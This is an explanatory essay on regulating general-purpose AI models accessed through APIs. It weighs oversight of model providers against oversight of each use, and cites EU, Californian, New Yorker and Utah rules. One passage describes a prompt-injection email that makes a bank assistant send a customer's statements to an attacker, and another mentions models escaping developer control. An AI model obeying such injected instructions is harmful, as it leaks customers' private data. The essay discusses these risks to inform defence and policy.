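# Can regulators still oversee general-purpose AI models once businesses use them through APIs?

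## How businesses use AI models through APIs, and what oversight requires

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. The same model may sort a hospital's mail and answer a shopper's question about a late parcel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies develop such models. A business usually uses one through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from the business's software to the model and returns the answers. The business does not hold a copy of the model. The company that develops the model and offers it to others is the model provider, and a company that builds the model into its own product or operations is a downstream business.

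Regulators oversee general-purpose AI models with tools they made for other things. Product law starts from a product's purpose. A lift carries people, for example, so an inspector tests whether it carries them safely. While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) pointed out in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that general-purpose models have no settled purpose. They cited OpenAI's figures for GPT-3, which was by then used in more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes. A bank supervisor may know what a bank uses a model for, but the model runs on another company's servers, perhaps in another country. Whether anyone can still set, check and enforce requirements for these models depends a good deal on which company holds which parts of the system, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

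### One request through a bank's complaints assistant

Suppose a bank uses a chat assistant to handle complaints. A customer writes that the bank has charged the same overdraft fee twice and asks for a refund. The customer has only the message, the reply, and perhaps a screenshot of both. They can complain to the bank or to an ombudsman, but may not know that another company's model wrote the reply.

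The message goes first to the bank's own software. That software looks up the account, copies the last few weeks of transactions, finds the passage on fees in the bank's complaints policy, and combines these and the message with standing instructions from the bank's developers. The instructions might tell the model to be courteous, offer no refund above £50, and hand the conversation to a member of staff if the customer mentions debt. An API model ordinarily retains nothing between requests, so it answers without any information the software leaves out.

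The bank therefore holds the instructions, the customer's data and its own log of what it sent and what came back. It also decides whether a reply can become a draft for a clerk to check, go straight to the customer, or trigger a refund. When OpenAI (2020) opened its first API, it listed measures that make an application safer, including keeping a person in the loop, filtering the output and limiting the topics. A downstream business can take nearly all of these measures itself. The bank could change most of these settings in an afternoon, but it can change the model only through whatever further training the provider offers.

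Businesses often buy access to a model through a cloud company. A bank that already stores its data with one has good reason to buy model access there too, because its lawyers have already read the contract. Küspert and colleagues list other routes to market, including resale by technology consultancies and online marketplaces for models. A reseller may pass the customer's request on to the provider, or it may run a licensed copy of the model on its own servers, in which case the text need not reach the provider. In September 2020, three months after launching its API, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020). In the bank's case, the reseller holds the account and the billing record, so it knows how much the bank uses the model and can suspend the account. Contracts determine how much of the bank's text the reseller keeps and whether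 the provider sees any of it, and an outsider cannot infer their terms from the product.

The model that answers a request is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that were fixed during training. Software may first screen the request against the provider's rules. The model then generates the reply a fragment at a time, and a second filter may screen the result. When a business connects directly to the provider, the provider holds the parameters, the filters and, for a limited time, a log. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* announced that the company would keep API data for 30 days by default and would no longer train on it unless the customer opted in. Such terms differ between providers and change over time. They protect the business's customers, but a provider that has deleted its logs cannot reconstruct what its model wrote to one of them months earlier.

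Only the provider can retrain the model, tighten a filter or retire a version, and the change reaches every business that uses that version. But its logs don't show what happens outside the API, such as whether the bank actually charged the fee twice or whether the customer got the money.

The reply then returns by the same route. The bank's software may check the sum against the ledger before displaying anything, and it files the exchange with the complaint. Suppose the reply gives the wrong deadline for going to the ombudsman. The bank may have supplied an out-of-date policy page, or it may have instructed the model to keep answers short, which led the model to leave out the conditions attached to the deadline. Alternatively, the provider may have replaced the model version the week before with one that handles dates differently. The bank has the evidence for the first two causes and can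 fix them itself, but it needs the provider's help with the third.

Writing for British policymakers, Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some companies that deal directly with customers, perhaps small ones, will lack the power, access or capability to address every risk. These companies therefore need information from further up the chain and a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them. Different regulators also oversee different parts of the chain. In Brown's example of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer, the UK's medicines regulator assesses the tool, the care regulator inspects the hospital, and the data protection authority can ask for documents about the models inside. EU law gives companies different legal roles according to their place in the chain.

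### Hosted and open-weight models

The bank in this example uses a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to the model's provider or a cloud company. Customers send requests to the model but never hold a copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Küspert and colleagues describe API access as a continuing exchange between provider and customer, and a download as a single transaction. After a download, the provider has no usage logs to check and no customer account it can close.

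If the bank ran its assistant on an open-weight model in its own data centre, it would hold the model, the instructions and all the logs. It could examine the model's parameters directly and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can improve the tone of a letter, but it can also weaken safeguards. A bank supervisor would find all of this material at a company it already supervises. But a regulator who learned of a dangerous flaw in the model could not order any one company to fix every copy. The developer could publish a corrected version, but holders of the old one could keep using it.

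In 2020, OpenAI gave the ability to adjust access as one reason for choosing an API. It could not predict what people would build, so it considered widening access over time safer than publishing a model it could no longer restrict. It listed commercial reasons first, saying that API sales would help pay for its research.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Large models need expensive hardware, and Küspert and colleagues noted that platforms such as Hugging Face, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud already let customers run published models on the platforms' machines. A bank that does so sends its requests through an API, and the platform can cut it off, but the same parameters remain available for download elsewhere. The use of an API therefore does not establish who controls the model.

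### From a gated API to general business use

For a short period, OpenAI knew roughly what every business was building on its model. It launched its API in June 2020 as a private beta, open only to customers and uses it approved. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was, who the end users were, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. Within months, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access.

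In November 2021 OpenAI abolished the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021). It continued to review applications before launch until March 2023, when it dropped the requirement, explaining that its automated monitoring had improved. In under three years, the check had changed from a person asking what a product was for before launch to software looking for signs of misuse in the traffic afterward. Reviewing every application in advance would have been hard at the volumes that followed, but ending the review removed the one routine occasion on which a business had to explain its intended use to OpenAI before going live.

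It is hard to say how many businesses now use general-purpose models through APIs, because the main official surveys count AI of any kind, including voice recognition and older machine learning, and do not separate out API access. But the share of EU businesses using any AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, and to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). About 9% of EU companies used AI to generate text, speech or code, which is probably the nearest official proxy for use of general-purpose models.

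National statistics offices have since published 2026 figures on businesses' use of AI. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts the Finnish share at 55% in spring, up 17 percentage points from the year before. The share in Latvia is far lower, at 18.5%, although 62.9% of large companies there use AI, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

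The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share of employer businesses that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the data. The series has two breaks, both caused by changes to the question, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question from the production of goods or services to any business function, and in October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The second change seems to have had little effect on the answers, since the figure for the two weeks to 1 November was 25.0%.

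These averages don't show how concentrated AI use is in large firms and in certain industries, such as finance. In Willison's average of six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in early May, compared with about 14% in retail. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, reports a much higher figure, with 69% of firms actively using AI. Part of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys and how heavily large firms are weighted. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of US firms use AI, but the figure rises to 32% when the same firms are weighted by number of employees.

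Use is also still fairly shallow. In the same working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI apply it in three or fewer business functions. According to the paper, employees also sometimes use AI for work at firms that have not formally adopted it, which is more awkward for a regulator. If asked to list its AI systems, such a firm would give an incomplete answer even if it answered honestly.

### Five tests of effective oversight

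Oversight is effective if a regulator can notice when something goes wrong and do something about it. It does not have to prevent every failure; bank supervision, for example, has continued despite many bank failures. Five tests determine whether oversight of general-purpose models used by businesses meets this standard.

1. A regulator can state a criterion. The wording has to be precise enough for two competent inspectors to agree on most cases. "The assistant gives the correct deadline for going to the ombudsman" qualifies, and "the model is safe" does not.
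2. An inspector can measure compliance. Some procedure has to show whether the model or product meets the criterion, and the result has to hold for the product as customers meet it, with the bank's instructions and data attached.
3. The regulator can see the use. It can find out which businesses rely on which model, what they use it for, and what has gone wrong.
4. Someone answers for a failure. An identifiable company has a legal duty to put things right, and it has enough control over the cause to do so.
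5. A regulator can compel a correction. It can order a change, a restriction or a withdrawal (an end to access, or a suspension of it), and the order takes effect soon enough to matter.

Brown's framework for dividing responsibility along a supply chain rests on transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability, which cover much of the last three tests. The first two tests need separate treatment because a regulator with full access to every log still needs to know what a good result looks like. An arrangement can also pass a test at one point in the chain and fail it at another. For example, the bank's supervisor can probably make the bank rewrite its instructions within a week, but has no obvious way to make a foreign provider retrain a model.

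People disagree over where in the chain the tests are easiest to pass, or whether anyone can still pass them. One view is that regulators should oversee the model provider, because a small number of companies make the models and a correction by the provider reaches every product built on them. Another is that regulators should oversee each use, because the harm depends on what a bank or a hospital does with the model, and regulators already understand banks and hospitals. A third is that they should control who gets access and when, with the most capable models going first to vetted users and then to everyone else in stages. The most pessimistic view is that the models are already in too many products and too many copies for any authority to trace or recall them.

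## The case for overseeing the model provider

People who want regulators to concentrate on the model provider point out that a hospital, a bank and a retailer that build on the same model all inherit its faults. The few companies that make the leading models can test a model before anyone else uses it, and can correct a hosted one for every customer at once. A regulator that oversees the customers instead has to deal with thousands of companies.

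### Why rules for each sector leave gaps

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed version of this argument. It covers "frontier" models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety on a large scale, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Many of the AI rules in force or proposed at the time applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks.

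One reason to oversee model providers is that they don't fully know what they are selling. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular abilities can improve suddenly, though researchers dispute how often. Nobody can test for every task, and customers then extend the model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools such as a search engine. Some faults come to light very late, as when a user found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Safeguards are also unreliable, because users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

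A provider that sells API access to anyone who signs up cannot predict which customers will discover a dangerous ability, and the most dangerous customers won't be banks or hospitals. A bank supervisor has no authority over a criminal with an API account, but the provider can at least close the account. Providers are also far fewer than users, since in 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to use.

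Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed that governments oversee frontier models from development onward. Experts would draw up safety standards, regulators would get information through disclosure, audits and whistleblowers, and some authority would make companies comply. Before release, each developer would assess a model's dangers and let outsiders examine the model, then repeat the assessment when new information arrived. Anderljung and colleagues reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and milder measures look inadequate.

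Catastrophes are only part of the case. Ezell and Loeb (2023), in *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, argue that the harms of these models are correlated across sectors and uses. Suppose a model tends to write colder letters to people with foreign names. A hospital regulator and a housing ombudsman might each receive one complaint and have little reason to suspect the model. An authority that collected reports from every sector could notice the pattern and take it to the provider. Ezell and Loeb want this kind of monitoring and investigation after release to complement the work of existing US regulators, and say it may require a new agency.

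Another argument for overseeing the provider is that it is fairer to downstream businesses. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, attached most duties to high-risk uses, which effectively exempted companies whose models had no fixed use. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, objected that developers could then profit from products built on their models while evading responsibility for them. Downstream businesses would be responsible instead, although they usually cannot inspect the training data or find out what the developer failed to test.

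Gebru and colleagues, who wrote mainly about bias, privacy and the power of large developers, agreed with *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators had to start with the developer. Their agreement matters because a reader might suspect that this conclusion suited some of the paper's contributors. *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it concedes that regulation can increase the power of established companies.

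### Duties under the EU AI Act

The final AI Act places duties directly on providers. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. It must supply this on request to the authorities, including the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The provider must also give downstream businesses enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. This last duty is the most useful in the chapter for the bank with the complaints assistant, because it gives the bank a legal basis for expecting an account of the model's limitations before connecting it to customers.

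Article 53 also requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models whose parameters are public need not prepare either set of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The definition covers effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which is similar to Ezell and Loeb's point about correlated harms. The Act identifies these models by a threshold of training compute, but the European Commission says it can also designate others based on criteria that include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Heavy use through an API can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules.

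For these models, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The incident duty has a drafting problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that Article 55 imposes the duty on providers of models, but the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use.

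The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of this, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model against that standard, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The signatory must normally give the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time the model reaches the market.

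The signatory must then keep monitoring the model through such means as user feedback, public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It also gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. It must revise its report if it has reason to think its original justification no longer holds. The listed grounds include a material change in how people use the model or build it into products. For its most capable models, the signatory normally sends an update at least every six months.

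The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The signatory must report even if the causal link is only suspected. The first report can be incomplete, and the analysis of causes can follow.

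These duties are being phased in. They have applied since August 2025 to models that came onto the market that month or later, but providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

### Duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

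Such a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Any covered developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. In addition, a large developer must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, which customers would not see.

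After discovering a "critical safety incident", a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York allows much less time for reporting incidents. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from when it determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies. Large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial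 Services. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but lawmakers dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's law does protect whistleblowers.

California and New York both set a very high bar for harm. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that gave a million bank customers the wrong deadline for a complaint would fall outside both laws. The two states have thus adopted much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed, but very little of what Ezell and Loeb proposed.

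The revenue threshold and the reports on internal use suggest the somewhat different idea of regulating the company as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate frontier AI firms this way, intended to avoid the shortcomings of rules that attach to particular models or uses. Company-level rules would still concentrate oversight on the provider, and would mainly change what brings a company under the law.

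### A leaked medical letter and a misdirected bank statement

The benefit of overseeing the provider depends on where a fault lies. Gebru and colleagues point out that models can memorise and reproduce private details from their training data, including addresses and medical documents. Suppose a model has memorised a woman's medical letter and reveals her diagnosis when a request contains her full name. The bank's assistant, a recruiter's screening tool and a travel agent's chatbot could all reveal it if they use that model. None of these businesses has seen the training data, so none knows to look for the letter.

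The provider could search its training data, block the passage with an output filter, and leave the letter out of the next model. A single order to the provider would protect the woman in every product that sends its requests through that filter, so the order would achieve more as more businesses used the model. If the leak broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights, a provider that had signed the Code would also have to report it within 15 days of learning of its model's role. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require a report.

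Gebru and colleagues go further and argue that only changing the model itself can address such harms. That seems too strong, because the bank could withhold any personal details that don't appear in its own records. A provider's correction also reaches every customer, even when it is clumsy. For example, if the provider responded to leaked phone numbers by blocking all phone numbers, the bank's assistant could no longer give out the bank's helpline number.

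Now suppose the bank connects its assistant to an email inbox and lets it attach account statements to its replies. Anderljung and colleagues describe an attack on this kind of product, in which someone sends an email that looks harmless to a person but contains text that the model treats as instructions. An attacker could use such an email to make the bank's assistant send them another customer's statements. The provider can train the model to resist such instructions, which would benefit every business with an email assistant. But Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers could reliably prevent misuse in new situations.

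The bank has a simpler remedy. It can restrict its software to sending statements to the address on file for the account, whatever the model writes. The provider could not have known during testing that this bank would connect these tools, and the request may not show which address is on file. If a regulator had authority over only the provider, it might obtain a more resistant model, but the bank's software would still let the assistant send statements to strangers.

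If the error came from an out-of-date fee table in the bank's own files, improving the model would not help, because it would still repeat the wrong fee. SB 53 makes a similar distinction for catastrophes by excluding harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The model that followed the attacker's email did contribute to the harm, so a comparable rule for ordinary failures would still involve both companies.

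The cause of unfair treatment is harder to identify. If a recruiter's tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men, the cause might be the model, the recruiter's instructions or the past hiring decisions the recruiter supplied as examples. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that researchers still have a limited understanding of how a provider's choices affect fairness downstream. It recommends that providers study this connection and disclose whom they serve, and that the businesses closer to users run their own rigorous evaluations. For now, a regulator could order a provider to retrain a model without knowing whether the recruiter's rankings would become fairer.

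### Uses the provider did not foresee

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider a general-purpose model a poor target for regulation in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Many of the tools policymakers use for AI date from when a system did one job. The provider of a model with no settled purpose might test many imagined uses and still miss the one that causes harm. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a passage that Anderljung and colleagues quote, that despite extensive testing it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology.

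A provider might also respond by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms and doing nothing more. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the EU's member states proposed exempting from their obligations any providers that excluded such uses in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues called this a dangerous loophole. Requiring providers to foresee every use would probably make such disclaimers more attractive.

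Supporters of provider-level oversight can accept that nobody foresees every use, because some hazards don't depend on who the customer is. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, lists disinformation, toxic content, malware and help with chemical weapons among the risks that a provider can foresee in general terms. Gebru and colleagues argue that a model's adaptability is itself a reason to regulate it, because a developer can look for sources of risk without imagining each product.

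The provider's duties continue after release. Under the Code, a signatory has to explain its assumptions about how customers will use the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Suppose it assumed that people would check the model's drafts before acting on them, and a year later many customers were letting the model make payments unsupervised. Failing to predict this would not breach the Code, but once the signatory became aware of the change, it would have to reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable and, if it was not, add safeguards or restrict access. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this with medicines, whose makers and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval because trials cannot reveal them all.

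I find no good answer to that argument in principle, but in practice the duty covers only what the provider knows.

Under the Code, signatories need only document what they know about how customers have integrated a model, and the Code specifically requires them to monitor a model inside finished products only when those products are their own. A provider may recognise a request for help with a weapon from the text that passes through the API, but if a bank's system refunds the wrong customer, that text may not reveal the mistake, and the provider then depends on the bank or the customer to report it.

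## The case for overseeing each use instead of the model

A reply that states a customer's bank balance is good service if the customer receives it and a data breach if anyone else does. The words are the same either way, so no test of the model alone could distinguish the two cases. People who want regulators to oversee each use think most questions about AI safety are like this. They would let the authorities that already supervise banks and clinics set criteria for what those businesses do with a model.

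### Why safety depends on the setting

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate the point with phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. A phishing email usually reads like any other email about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or the attachment, which the model isn't shown, so a provider could make its model refuse every phishing email only by making it refuse to write emails.

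Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in biology, where most questions someone would ask while developing a weapon are ordinary questions about bioengineering. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterward. They therefore want most defences placed where the output would cause harm. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, can stop a scam whether a person or a model wrote it.

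The phishing example is somewhat less convincing than it was in 2024. It assumes that someone asks the model for one email and does the rest without it. Many models now work as agents that carry out whole tasks, and an agent that wrote the email, built the fake login page and collected the passwords would have access to plenty of evidence of phishing. The argument still holds, though, because a careful attacker could split the work between several accounts.

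Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, because someone who reviews hundreds of requests from one account can judge intent better than a model can from a single request. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

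Ordinary errors are a greater risk to a bank's customers than bioweapons are, and safety engineering offers better support for overseeing each use to address such errors. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers studying the safety of the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically examine questions that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

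A system that does well in its developer's tests can fail where it is used. The software company Epic has a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that the tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The provider of a general-purpose model has even less reason to expect its test results to hold in a particular ward, because it must test for thousands of possible uses, while Epic's tool had only one.

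### What rules for models leave out

A general-purpose model's variety of uses makes it a poor target for regulation, and Wang and colleagues name three other ways in which it differs from a system that does one task. Evaluators struggle to test it reliably, it raises legal questions that call for different expertise, and so many companies share in building and using it that responsibility is hard to assign.

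This argument depends mostly on how varied the uses of general-purpose models are. Older AI systems mostly supported decisions, such as whom to hire or which tenant to accept, and these uses raised similar worries about fairness and explanation. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write a children's story, draft a contract or produce code. The story might be unsuitable for children, the contract might expose a client's secrets, and the code might let hackers in. A single rule for all these uses has to ignore what makes each one risky and can only cover technical properties, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

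The threshold of 10^26 operations in California and New York fits this description. It is easy to define, but a regulator can't tell from it whether a model is screening tenants or writing birthday cards. Supporters can fairly reply that those laws are about catastrophes, and that a model's general ability may be the best available warning of one. Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to use technical measures sparingly. They would rather regulate uses and their effects, and consider everything that contributes to the risk of a use, including constraints that have nothing to do with AI.

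Overseeing a particular use also makes testing easier. When a system has one task, evaluators know what counts as success and which inputs to expect, and another team can repeat the test. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators of general-purpose models lose all of this, but much of it comes back once a business gives the model a particular job. If a bank uses a model only to answer complaints about overdraft fees, an inspector can test it without a theory of what the model can do in general. The inspector can collect 500 old complaints, work out the right answers from the bank's rules, and count how many of the model's replies are correct.

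Most of the work of overseeing each use would not require a new authority. For years before ChatGPT, regulators applied existing rules on employment, credit and housing to AI systems. Financial regulators already have views on what counts as a fair reply to a complaint, and banks have a strong reason to follow those views because they need to keep their licences.

A more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available. It treats alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as one of a broad set of defences. The paper doesn't propose use-based regulation as such, but if its prediction is right, regulators will need protections that work whichever model a business or a criminal chooses.

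They think, however, that existing institutions need serious reform, even though they are an important source of stability, and that people who defend the status quo for its own sake block useful technology. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Similarly, a medicines regulator could fail patients by holding back a good tool as well as by approving a bad one.

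### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing this approach in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

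*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that the app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the AI can choose only from a short list of these treatments.

The AI gains independence in stages, according to ABC News's account of the company's announcement. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month and every case that involves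 a side effect or that the app has escalated. To move on to the next stage, Nolla must obtain the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

These criteria work with any underlying model because they concern the prescription. A dermatologist can judge from a patient's photographs and history whether a cream is suitable without knowing how many parameters the model has. The test would be the same whether Nolla trained its own model or bought access to someone else's through an API, and Utah could repeat it if Nolla switched models. The short list of drugs also works with any model. As long as Nolla's software enforces it, even a model that makes serious mistakes cannot prescribe an opioid.

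The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also makes clear who answers for a mistake, since it holds Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the company had to submit them to the state before launch. The state has considerable power over Nolla because the company needs this agreement to operate. The agreement relaxes certain rules for twelve months, and only for the services in Nolla's proposal.

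The targets are less demanding than they sound. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of patients). With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. Even a 0.6% rate would be alarming for an acne cream, so the target can detect a very high rate of serious harm, but meeting it wouldn't show that the service is as safe as a dermatologist. Agreement with physicians may be a more sensitive measure, but physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may be inclined to accept it, which would raise the agreement rate.

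The monthly sample has a similar weakness. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month, and a new version of the model starts making a mistake in one prescription out of 50. The physician checks 20 of them. The chance that none of the 20 contains the mistake is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the first month's review would probably miss the problem unless a patient reported a side effect. Utah could deal with this by requiring Nolla to return to full review whenever the model changes, provided Nolla knows when it changes.

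An earlier Utah pilot gives some idea of how this kind of oversight works over time. Doctronic, a company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a human doctor first issued. About 190 common drugs are eligible, but painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs are not, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). About three months after launch, the state had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

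At that point, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. So the pilot had shown that a small state office can get useful information about an AI product from the company that runs it, but not yet what happens when practitioners stop authorising each renewal. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state has since approved three more healthcare pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

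Some doctors think Utah is moving too fast. Sunil quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who said that with the Doctronic pilot, the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. They and the state disagree about how strict the standards should be, but both would apply them to the act of prescribing.

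But acne is an easy case, and Nolla says it chose the condition partly because it is well understood and low risk. Physicians can usually agree on a suitable treatment, and a bad reaction to a cream tends to show up quickly. An employer may need years to find out whether its software chose the right candidate, and it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Most businesses also need no permission to start using AI, so no regulator can hold them at the first stage until the results look good.

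### When a business cannot inspect its model

The main objection to overseeing each use is that it makes a business answer for a model it may be unable to examine. Suppose a lender uses a model to summarise loan applications, and its staff notice that applicants from one town now get harsher summaries. The lender can change its instructions to the model, remove addresses from the applications, or stop using the model. But if the regulator asks why the summaries became harsher, the lender may have to ask the provider.

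Even without knowing why the summaries went wrong, a supervisor can order the lender to stop using them, just as a food inspector can take a contaminated product off the shelf before finding the source. A lender that is responsible for its results also has a reason to choose a provider that explains its models well. But some faults are too rare or too subtle for a business to find by counting bad outcomes, and a small lender has little bargaining power over a company the size of Google.

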